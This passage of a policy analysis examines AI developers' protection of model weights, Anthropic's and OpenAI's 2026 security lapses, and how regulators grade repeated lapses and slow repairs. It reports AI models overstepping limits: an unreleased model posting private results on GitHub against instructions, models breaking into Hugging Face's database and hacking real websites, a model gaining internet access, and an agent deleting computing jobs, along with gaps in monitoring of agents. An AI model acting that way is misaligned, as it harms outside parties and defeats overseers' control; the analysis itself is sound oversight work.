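These accounts omit most of what an auditor would want to know, including who assessed the systems, which systems they examined, when they did so, and whether anyone attacked the systems or only read documents. RAND's levels describe the protection of particular weights, so a single grade for a whole company may hide large differences between its newest model and an old checkpoint.

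RAND's scale has no grade between SL2 and SL3, so a company rated "slightly below" SL3 has shown only that it can probably stop a lone professional with $10,000. It has not shown that it can stop a crime syndicate or an insider. Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter criminals, but that would require SL3.

The claim that neither company could reliably stop a determined state is much better supported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already placed frontier companies at roughly SL3 in mid-2026, and Anthropic says much the same about itself.

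Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. Anthropic said protecting the most advanced models from states was a national security challenge. A spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers (ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*).

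Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this work four days before the ratings appeared. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the next model's delay. Because delaying a model is costly, it is better evidence of serious intent than a statement. The 18,000 repairs are harder to interpret because nobody has said how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

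### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading on rud.is, describes an appendix on weights in which Anthropic says its protections are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is yet protected against these attackers. Its admission about its own security is credible because a company gains little by understating its security, but it is in a worse position to judge its competitors.

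Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. The company keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. Attackers are improving faster than defences as models become more capable. And as developers make distillation and anonymous use harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, and a rule that machines may run only approved programs. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so a reader cannot tell whether the two-person rule applies everywhere or exempts half the engineering staff. It is reasonable to hide the caveats from attackers, but someone independent should read them.

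Outside review has not become routine. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public reviews. The policy also recommends SL4 for the industry, one level above Anthropic's highest level in the reported assessments.

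The August report also corrected a mistake in the company's earlier self-assessment. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious problem in the report. rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic did not know about the gap when it rated this risk in February, which shows that an honest company can rate itself wrongly when the control that failed is also the one that would have revealed the failure.

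Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is also sparse in places. One monitor checked only 0.2 per cent of a category of internal traffic. If an agent misbehaved across 50 requests, a monitor sampling at that rate at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in that category.

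### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The start-up had worked through Anthropic's programme for outsiders to report security flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Their AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

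Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models (UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*). Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact and account details for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not accessed source code, weights, customers' messages or the models' answers.

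Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much the break-in matters and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Inc. Russia gives the fullest summary of both positions. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

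Cathedral and Anthropic each have a reason to favor their own account. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but added that connecting such software safely is a problem for the whole industry. An auditor could settle much of the dispute by comparing Cathedral's record of its agents' commands with the software suppliers' logs. The rules for future tests should require testers to hand over such records.

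The intrusion is better evidence about the security of know-how than of weights, because Cathedral, a small company, reached Slack messages about advanced models in half a day. It does not show that Cathedral could have stolen the weights, or that they were safe, since no account describes the agents trying to reach them and failing. An unnamed senior US official reasoned that if a new company could break in, Chinese agencies would have little difficulty. That is plausible for the business systems but not necessarily for the weights.

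Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. According to Mathur, it has since begun replacing some outside software with its own, with Claude's help. This removes some suppliers, but the new code also needs testing.

### Whether embedded assessors check security

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).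 Each of the four publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements may not include an audit of weight security. The four organisations are known mainly for studying what models can do, how they behave and how they work inside, not for testing data centre security. Employee-like access may not be enough for such an audit either, because a security auditor needs to see the weights, the full access list and the security logs, which an ordinary employee at a well-run company cannot open.

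METR's earlier work at Anthropic covered only part of the company's security. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, rud.is reports. Anthropic has fixed some of them. An agent with access to sensitive systems is a possible insider threat, so this was a real test of one security control. But METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report covered only the section on automated research.

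METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why outside readers are useful. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models as evidence on risk. The review concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR published one review of the text it originally received and another that took expected corrections into account, so readers can see what changed.

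A board or regulator that wants to rely on embedded assessors should ask for their written scope. The scope should cover whether they can read the inventory of weights, the redacted caveats and the logs of outgoing data, and whether they may attack the systems or bring in people who can. The access list should also include the assessors' own accounts.

Amodei proposes a law that would require some of this. Developers would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. This is close to the first of the four options that Mitch and colleagues describe.

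### Why silence is weak evidence

The more likely a company would have been to notice a theft of its weights, the more reassuring it is that none is known. Companies under suspicion often point out that nobody has stolen their weights, or at least that nobody knows of a theft. ynet notes that the December 2026 reports contain no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone stole a developer's weights last year, and that the developer would notice 40 per cent of thefts. Among 1,000 such developers, 100 would lose their weights. Forty of them would notice and 60 would not. The 900 that lost nothing would also have nothing to report, so 960 would be silent, 60 of them wrongly. In symbols,

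P(theft | silence) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 0.0625.

A year with no detected theft therefore lowers the estimate only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the developer noticed 90 per cent of thefts, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

People outside the company learn even less, because a developer may notice a theft and tell nobody. This is a realistic possibility, since California's law does not require an incident report for a theft that has hurt nobody. If only half of the developers that notice a theft disclose it, the estimate for an outsider who has heard of no theft is about 8 per cent.

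A year without a detected theft is also stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state. Criminals may try to sell or publish the weights, whereas a spy agency wants nobody to know it has them. Suppose the 10 per cent consists of a 4 per cent chance of theft by criminals and a 6 per cent chance of theft by a state. If the company would notice 80 per cent of criminal thefts and about 13 per cent of state thefts, it would still notice 40 per cent overall. After a year in which it notices nothing, the chance that criminals stole the weights falls to under 1 per cent, but the chance that a state did is still above 5 per cent.

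A company can estimate its detection rate by staging thefts of dummy files without warning the staff who watch for thefts. If the staff notice eight of 20 thefts, the best estimate is 40 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 64 per cent. In the example, that range puts the chance of theft between about 4 and 8 per cent. The result applies only to thieves about as skilled as the testers.

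The public record of thefts is short. RAND's 2024 list contains one leaked frontier model and arguably a second. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology, but this was not a theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says they did not reach the weights. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but took far longer to discover it.

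Other incidents at Anthropic were also discovered late or by luck. thezvi points out that the company found three cases of its models hacking real websites during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Nobody would notice stolen weights this way, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

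In September 2026, members of Congress asked for data on attempted thefts. This data could be more useful than a count of successful thefts if companies say how far each attempt got and how they discovered it. The number of attempts alone means little, because a company that reports none may have had no attackers or may have failed to detect them. Companies' answers can also be incomplete. In a follow-up letter about the tests that reached real websites, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents it found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

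Laws that require companies to report incidents do not solve this problem, because the duty begins only once a company knows about an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this point about models that reached the internet, and describes how expensive it was to find them. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to report and saves the cost of searching. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring regular searches and staged thefts, and by asking for the results even when the company finds nothing.

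## Judging repeated lapses and slow repairs

A lapse is a failure to apply a precaution that the law requires or the company has promised, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Even careful companies have lapses. To judge a lapse, a reviewer needs to know how the weakness arose, how quickly the company dealt with it and whether it had happened before. The damage alone is a poor guide, because a thief may exploit a small mistake within an hour and never notice a serious one.

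### What to ask about a lapse

Six questions cover most of what a reviewer needs:

- What did the lapse expose, and to whom?
- Did the company know about the weakness, or had someone warned it?
- How much would a fix have cost?
- Who found the problem?
- How long did the company take to contain it, repair the cause and tell the people affected?
- Has the same cause produced a lapse before?

The asset inventory should provide most of the answer to the first question. If a copy of unreleased weights was exposed to the internet for a weekend, that is a grave lapse even if nobody downloaded it. Nuclear regulators treat near misses this way. NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, a staff paper, calls the potential consequences of a violation substantial if only luck prevented the harm, and low if at least one reliable barrier remained. By that test, the exposure would be much less serious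 if the file was encrypted and the key was stored securely.

A reviewer should consider the answers about knowledge and cost together, because the worst combination is a known weakness with a cheap fix. The reviewer can make a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. If a weakness gives thieves a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of taking weights whose loss would cost everyone a total of $20.5 billion, as in the earlier example, each day of delay adds about $2 million to the expected loss. A company that waits 60 days to avoid a $5 million interruption to its research adds about $123 million.

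Some repairs are slow for good reasons. A developer can't quickly replace thousands of chips that fail to protect their memory. But it can move its most valuable weights to other machines in the meantime, and it should have a plan with dates for the rest.

It matters who found the problem because a company that finds its own faults has checks that work. If a journalist or customer found it, the reviewer should ask which internal check ought to have caught it and how long that check had been missing it.

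### When the clock starts

After a lapse, a company has to contain the problem, repair it, and disclose it, and each step should be timed separately. Containment ends the exposure, for instance by closing an account. Repair removes the cause, and is complete only when a test shows that the fix works. Disclosure means telling the authorities and the people affected. A company may contain a problem in an hour and take a year to repair it, so a single "response time" can hide a slow repair.

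Companies tend to measure repair time from the day their security team confirmed the problem. US health-privacy rules are stricter, and measure the time for correcting a violation from the first date the organisation knew of it "or, by exercising reasonable diligence, would have known" (*Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). Reasonable diligence is the care and prudence expected of someone trying to satisfy a legal requirement in similar circumstances.

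Suppose an employee reports an unprotected copy of some weights on March 1, the security team opens the report on March 20, and an engineer removes the copy on April 5. The company may say the repair took 16 days. Under the health-privacy rule, it took 35, because the company would have known about the copy on March 1 if anyone had read the report then.

The NRC starts the period at a different point when it reviews a company's earlier violations. If the company found the fault, the period starts when it became aware of a problem that needed correcting. If inspectors found it, the period starts when they told the company to act. These dates are easier to prove, but on their own they would favour a company that avoids looking for faults, so the NRC separately asks whether the company should have found the fault sooner.

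The health-privacy rule is the better model for deciding when an AI developer's repair time starts, because otherwise a company could postpone the start indefinitely by never searching its logs. The reviewer should also record when the exposure began, since a thief could take advantage of it from that date whether or not the company knew.

The health rules allow 30 days for correction, which is far too long for containing exposed weights. Copying a 2-terabyte model at 1 megabyte per second would take only 23 days. Thirty days is a more sensible limit for repairing the cause of the exposure.

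### Four tiers of health-privacy penalty

The health-privacy rules set penalties according to what the organisation knew and how fast it acted. The table gives the regulation's amounts before adjustment for inflation.

| Tier | Conduct | Least per violation | Most per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not know, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $100 | $50,000 |
| 2 | Knew or should have known, but without wilful neglect | $1,000 | $50,000 |
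| 3 | Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $50,000 | Limited only by the yearly cap |

The yearly cap on penalties for identical violations is $1.5 million. Wilful neglect means a "conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference" to the duty to comply. An organisation not guilty of wilful neglect pays nothing if it corrects the violation within 30 days, or longer if the health department allows. Honest organisations therefore have a strong reason to repair faults quickly once they find them.

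A continuing violation counts as a new one every day, so the minimum penalty rises sharply at the 30-day line. If an organisation should have noticed a case of wilful neglect on the first day and corrects it after 29 days, the minimum is 29 × $10,000, or $290,000. After 31 days, the minimum would be 31 × $50,000, which exceeds the cap, so the organisation owes $1.5 million, about five times as much. Once the penalty reaches the cap, further delay adds nothing under that rule until the next calendar year. A regulator that copied this scheme for AI should let the penalty keep growing.

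HIPAA penalties have risen with inflation. For 2026, M3 Insurance's *Compliance FYI* gives a range of $145 to $73,011 for the lowest tier and a yearly cap of $2,190,294, and Accountable's *HIPAA Willful Neglect Penalty* gives a minimum of $73,011 for the highest tier. According to Prospyr's *HHS raises HIPAA violation penalties effective January 28 2026*, the department still chooses to apply lower maximum penalties and yearly caps to three of the four tiers, under a notice from 2019. Even the full cap would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the classification of violations into tiers is the part that transfers to AI.

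The department also considers whether the violation resembles earlier ones, whether the organisation tried to correct those, and how it responded to complaints and to the department's technical help. An organisation that tried a sensible repair and failed fares better than one that ignored the problem.

Organisations are responsible for their contractors too, if the contractor is legally their agent and was acting within that role. By this standard, a developer would be responsible for a labelling company that stored its data carelessly. It might not be responsible for a contractor's employee who lent a password to friends, but it could still be at fault for giving that employee too much access.

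### Repetition and correction in nuclear regulation

The NRC has the most precise definition of repetition. Its enforcement policy calls a violation repetitive if the company's corrective action for an earlier violation could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. The policy also applies the term when a previous finding falls within the past two years or the period between the last two inspections, whichever is longer.

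The first half of the definition is more useful for AI because it depends on causes, not dates. If a developer leaves weights in an open storage folder in March and leaves a different folder open in June, a proper repair in March would have included a search for other open folders. If the June lapse instead involved a bribed employee, that search would not have prevented it.

For a serious violation, the NRC normally chooses between no fine, a base fine and double the base fine. It grades violations on four levels of severity and considers fines for the top three. The lowest of those three covers violations that had, or could have had, moderate consequences.

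| Situation | Correction prompt and comprehensive | Correction slow or narrow |
|---|---|---|
| First moderate violation in the look-back period, not wilful | No fine | Base fine |
| Any other serious violation, and the company earns credit for finding it | No fine | Base fine |
| Any other serious violation, without that credit | Base fine | Double the base fine |

A company can therefore avoid a fine for a second serious violation by finding it first and repairing it properly, but a poor repair normally leads to a fine no matter who found the violation. The NRC can choose to be stricter or more lenient than this.

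To be prompt, a company must act immediately to restore safety. An excellent repair six months later does not make up for leaving the danger in place at the start. To be comprehensive, the company must deal with the root cause and check its other sites for the same fault. The NRC normally withholds credit if its inspectors had to push the company into a wider repair, even if the final result is good.

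The NRC's decision to credit a company for finding a fault depends partly on whether the company missed earlier chances to find it, such as an audit, an employee's warning or a notice about a similar problem at another company. But if the company finds the fault before it causes an event, the NRC normally gives credit even if the company could have found it earlier. This weakens the main objection to penalising repetition, that companies would stop looking for problems. A company that searches its logs and reports an old failure should be better off than one that waits for a journalist to discover it.

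The NRC can fine a company for each day of delay if the company knew about a violation of at least moderate significance and had a clear chance to correct it but did not. In 2000, the NRC set separate fines for losing some radioactive sources at about three times the cost of proper disposal, so that losing a source would not be cheaper than disposing of it. A regulator could similarly set the fine for forgotten copies of weights well above the cost of tracking and deleting them.

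The NRC revised its policy in February 2026 but kept the definition of repetition. According to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the revision clarified how companies earn credit for finding and correcting faults, and added definitions of isolated and programmatic violations. An isolated violation is an anomaly at a company that usually follows the rules. A programmatic violation concerns the framework itself, such as the procedures, training and supervision. If a developer requires two people to approve every release and one engineer skips the step, the lapse may be isolated. If nobody ever wrote the requirement, the lapse is programmatic, even if it has happened only once.

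### European factors and New York's larger second fine

European data protection law covers much of the same ground without a fixed formula. Article 83 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, lists the factors a regulator must consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. They include:

- how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what kinds of data it involved
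- whether it was intentional or negligent
- what the company did to limit the damage
- earlier infringements, and whether the company obeyed earlier orders on the same subject
- how the regulator learned of it, especially whether the company reported it
- any money the company gained or saved

The last factor applies to a company that did not repair a fault because the repair would have cost too much. The list assigns no weights to its factors, so two regulators could agree on every fact and still choose different fines. This makes fines harder to predict than under the NRC's scheme, but it allows a regulator to treat one enormous exposure as worse than five small ones.

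Most of the GDPR's security and breach-reporting duties carry a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Disobeying a regulator's order doubles the maximum to €20 million or 4 per cent, so a regulator has much more power over a company that delays a repair once it has ordered one. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the limits are €400 million and €800 million. These fines protect personal records in training data and would not apply if weights were stolen without any personal data.

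The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The later violation need not have the same cause, so a company whose first violation was filing a document late could face the higher limit if it later broke its own security framework.

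The original limits were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference matters for a developer deciding whether to buy the $100 million precaution in the earlier example, because four violations could have cost it that much under the original limits, and it would now take 34. A developer violates the act by failing to publish or file a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report a qualifying incident or not following its framework. A theft of weights is not itself a violation, and the victims cannot sue under the act.

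### The Microsoft review

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most useful example of an official judgement on a technology company's lapses. The board was a US government body in which officials and outside experts studied major incidents, but it could not fine anyone.

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558* counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. They had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge proof that they were legitimate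 users.

*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes the board's conclusions that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board's reasons closely match the questions a reviewer should ask about an AI developer.

Microsoft knew that old keys were a risk, because it used to replace them by hand. It stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to an outage, and it did not build a system to replace them automatically in time, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. The board found that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked, which is good evidence that better protection was practical. A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not detected.

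Microsoft was also slow to correct its account of the breach. In September 2023 it published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. By then it had also disclosed a separate intrusion by state-backed hackers.

The finding that the breach was preventable holds even though Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had stolen the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, it would have been useless to the hackers however they got it. Someone reviewing a theft of model weights can reason the same way. If the thief took a copy that the company should have deleted a year earlier, deleting it on time would have prevented that theft, even if the exact route remains unknown.

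The board blamed strategic decisions as well as technical errors, and asked Microsoft to publish a plan for reform. Joyce (2024), a board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated technology, and pointed to its Secure Future Initiative. Effort is a good sign, but results, such as the number of old keys that still work, would be better evidence.

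### What repetition proves

One lapse is weak evidence of carelessness, since careful companies have lapses too. Several can be much stronger. Suppose careful firms average 0.2 lapses a year and careless ones average 2, and that lapses happen independently at a steady rate. The chance that a firm with an average of λ has exactly k lapses in a year is then

λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

For three lapses, dividing the careless firm's chance by the careful firm's gives

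(2 / 0.2)³ × e^(−(2 − 0.2)) = 1,000 × 0.165, or about 165.

Three lapses in a year are about 165 times as likely at a careless firm as at a careful one. The odds that a firm with three lapses is careless also depend on how common careless firms are. If one firm in 20 is careless, the odds start at 1 to 19, and three lapses raise them to about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90 per cent.

The calculation is very sensitive to exposure, meaning how much the firm has that can go wrong. If the careful firm has ten times as many systems, contractors and releases as an ordinary one, it averages 2 lapses a year, the same as a careless firm of ordinary size. Three lapses would then be equally likely at either firm, so they would not help distinguish the two.

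A reviewer who knows the firm's size can compare it with a careless firm of the same size. With ten times the ordinary exposure, a careless firm would average 20 lapses, so three would be strong evidence of care. At these rates, three lapses point towards carelessness only if the firm has less than about 3.8 times the ordinary exposure. Nobody has measured such rates for AI developers, so a count of headlines can't establish whether a developer is careless. It helps to know how many opportunities there were for a lapse. Anthropic's three cases of models hacking real websites, for example, came from 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000.

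Honest firms can also look worse because they find and disclose more lapses. If the careful firm reveals 90 per cent of its lapses and the careless one 10 per cent, the public sees an average of 0.18 lapses a year at the careful firm and 0.2 at the careless one. Three public lapses are then only about 1.3 times as likely at the careless firm. A reviewer should give more weight to lapses that outsiders discovered, and should ask how thoroughly each firm searches for its own.

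The calculation also assumes that each lapse is a separate event. If one faulty setting exposed three databases, the reviewer should count one lapse. A single lapse is only about 1.7 times as likely at the careless firm, so counting it three times would make very weak evidence look damning.

A fault that returns after a repair is evidence about the quality of the repair. If a thorough repair has a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year and a superficial one has a 40 per cent chance, one recurrence within the year favours the superficial repair by 8 to 1. If the fault returns again within a year of a second repair, the two failures favour a habit of superficial repairs by 64 to 1. The NRC therefore defines repetition by what the earlier correction should have prevented.

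### Anthropic in March and April 2026

Anthropic had three public lapses in quick succession. In March a misconfigured publishing system exposed internal files, and days later the company published Claude Code's source code by mistake. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. A small online group started using the model without authorization the same day, and Bloomberg reported this on April 21, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

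*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls Anthropic's three lapses in two months "blunders" that demonstrate a low baseline of security. The number alone does look bad, but Anthropic is also larger, busier and more closely watched than most technology companies, so the causes of the lapses are more informative than how many there were.

The file exposure and the code leak were both failures to check something before making it public. Anthropic blamed human error for the code leak. That may be true, but the error was isolated only if someone skipped a working check. If the company had no such check, the failure was programmatic. A comprehensive repair after the first exposure would have covered every way the company publishes files. The company may not have had time to build that in the few days between the incidents, but it had time to require a second person to approve each release.

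The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview had a different cause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a member of the group that used the model worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication of any effect beyond the contractor. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the lapse more serious if true.

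The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, and it still had access when Bloomberg's article appeared, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the exposure lasted about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. That was a fast response, but the company's own monitoring had apparently failed to detect the group's use. Anthropic should have known sooner if an ordinary review of the contractor's accounts would have revealed that use, but it would take Anthropic's logs to establish whether it would have.

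Anthropic also had some warning, because Mercor had confirmed its breach by April 2, five days before the launch. The group used details from that breach. Anthropic could not have known exactly what outsiders had learned, but it could have assumed they had learned something about its systems and checked every contractor's access before announcing a model that many people would want to use.

Under the NRC's scheme, Anthropic would normally pay no fine for a first moderate violation that was not wilful if the repair was prompt and comprehensive, and a base fine if it was not. If the violation was more severe, or if regulators had already acted on one of the March lapses as a serious violation, the fine would also depend on who found the problem. A journalist found it, so Anthropic would get no credit and would normally pay the base fine for a good repair and double that for a poor one. Anthropic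 has published too little about the repair for outsiders to judge its quality. The Cathedral intrusion in October again came through other companies' systems. Correcting only contractors' access to models would probably not have prevented it, but a wider review of outside connections might have, so a reviewer should ask which of the two Anthropic did after April.

### OpenAI from July to October 2026

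Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two lapses that OpenAI disclosed on consecutive days in July. In one, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In the other, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database during a test.

| When | What happened | What OpenAI did |
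|---|---|---|
| No later than May | The unreleased model posted its results publicly | Withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use |
| July | OpenAI disclosed that incident and the break-in at Hugging Face | Published accounts of both |
| August 18 | No new incident announced | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward |
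| September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) is the source for the August pause, and OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is the source for the later one.

Another company lost control of its data in the break-in, which is more harm to outsiders than any of Anthropic's three lapses is known to have caused. There is no report that weights left OpenAI in either July incident.

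By May, OpenAI had reason to know that its models could get onto the internet against instructions. If the Hugging Face break-in came after that, as seems likely, a thorough repair of the first failure should have covered the isolated test environments too. The September incident is harder to excuse, since it followed two public failures and a pause. Three containment failures in about five months suggest that the early repairs were too narrow. The failures may have had different technical causes, but each let a model reach the internet when it should not have.

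OpenAI's responses became stronger. The company took down a model its own researchers liked using, although no law required it to. One employee wrote that it boded well for safety that the company had done this even though it slowed internal work. The company also lost eleven days of work on its most capable models during the September pause. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the general cause and not just the latest incident, so they come closer to what the NRC would call comprehensive. A regulator should give the company credit for acting voluntarily, then ask for the results of the containment tests.

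OpenAI's record on disclosure is weaker. It told the public about the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematical achievements without mentioning the misbehaviour. Micah Carroll, one of its safety researchers, said that the company had since improved the safeguards and put the model back into use, but this does not explain the delay. A company may need a few weeks to investigate before it can describe an incident accurately, but it can warn other developers that their models might do the same before it finishes the repair.

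The law put little pressure on OpenAI to hurry. Transformer reports that even the break-in at Hugging Face apparently would not have to be reported under the California or New York laws, or under SB 315, a similar law in Illinois. From January 2028, the Illinois law will require outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. An auditor could then compare the dates in a company's incident records with the deadlines in its plan, if the plan sets any.

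## When serious negligence should count as intentional release

Suppose one company leaves a dangerous model's weights on an open server, and another publishes an equally dangerous model on purpose. Strangers end up with the weights in both cases. Whether the law should treat the companies alike depends on whether they did the same harm, are equally to blame, and deserve the same penalty. These are separate questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the others. An inattentive driver who kills a pedestrian does the same harm as a murderer but is less to blame. A legislature may also set the same maximum penalty for two acts even if it considers one more blameworthy.

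Comparing serious negligence to intentional release matters only for models that are too dangerous to publish. Publishing weights is normally lawful, so treating an ordinary theft like a release would often excuse the developer. It is unclear which models are too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer may publish a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Until such tiers exist, a reviewer can start from the developer's own tests and its written reasons for keeping the weights closed, though purely commercial reasons are not an admission that the weights are dangerous.

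A model also stops being too dangerous to publish once anyone can download one that is just as dangerous. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The reviewer should therefore judge the danger as of the day of the loss. A developer may argue that its model added little to the risk from models already available, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

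### Stolen weights and published weights

According to Bengio and colleagues, stolen closed weights pose risks similar to those of published weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that plans to publish a model can remove dangerous material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. It can also give auditors early access and release the model to progressively larger groups. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models for harmful uses before publishing the models, to see how dangerous they could become. A company that relies on filtering requests to a closed model may have done none of this when a thief takes the weights.

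| | Developer publishes the weights | Thief posts them online | Thief keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power who finds a copy | The thief and chosen partners |
| Preparation for release | Possible | Probably none | Probably none |
| Benefit to the public | Research, cheaper products, private use | Some research, of doubtful legality | None |
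| Warning to defenders | Immediate | Usually quick | Perhaps never |
| Chance of recalling every copy | Practically none | Practically none | Very small |

The harm is therefore most similar to that of an intentional release when a thief posts the weights online. If a spy agency steals the weights and keeps them secret, the comparison depends on the kind of danger. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is more dangerous if a million people have it than if one agency does, but a model that finds flaws in power-station software may be more dangerous if only the agency has it, because the station's engineers don't know to look for those flaws.

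Publication also exposes the weights for certain, whereas poor security only makes exposure more likely. In the earlier example, skipping a $100 million precaution raises the yearly chance of theft from 1 to 5 per cent. Even if a theft would do as much damage as publication, skipping the precaution for a year adds only 4 per cent of that damage on average. Someone who judges the companies by the risk they chose to take will therefore blame the publisher much more, but the difference will be smaller for someone who judges them by what happened.

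### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by what a person knew and wanted.

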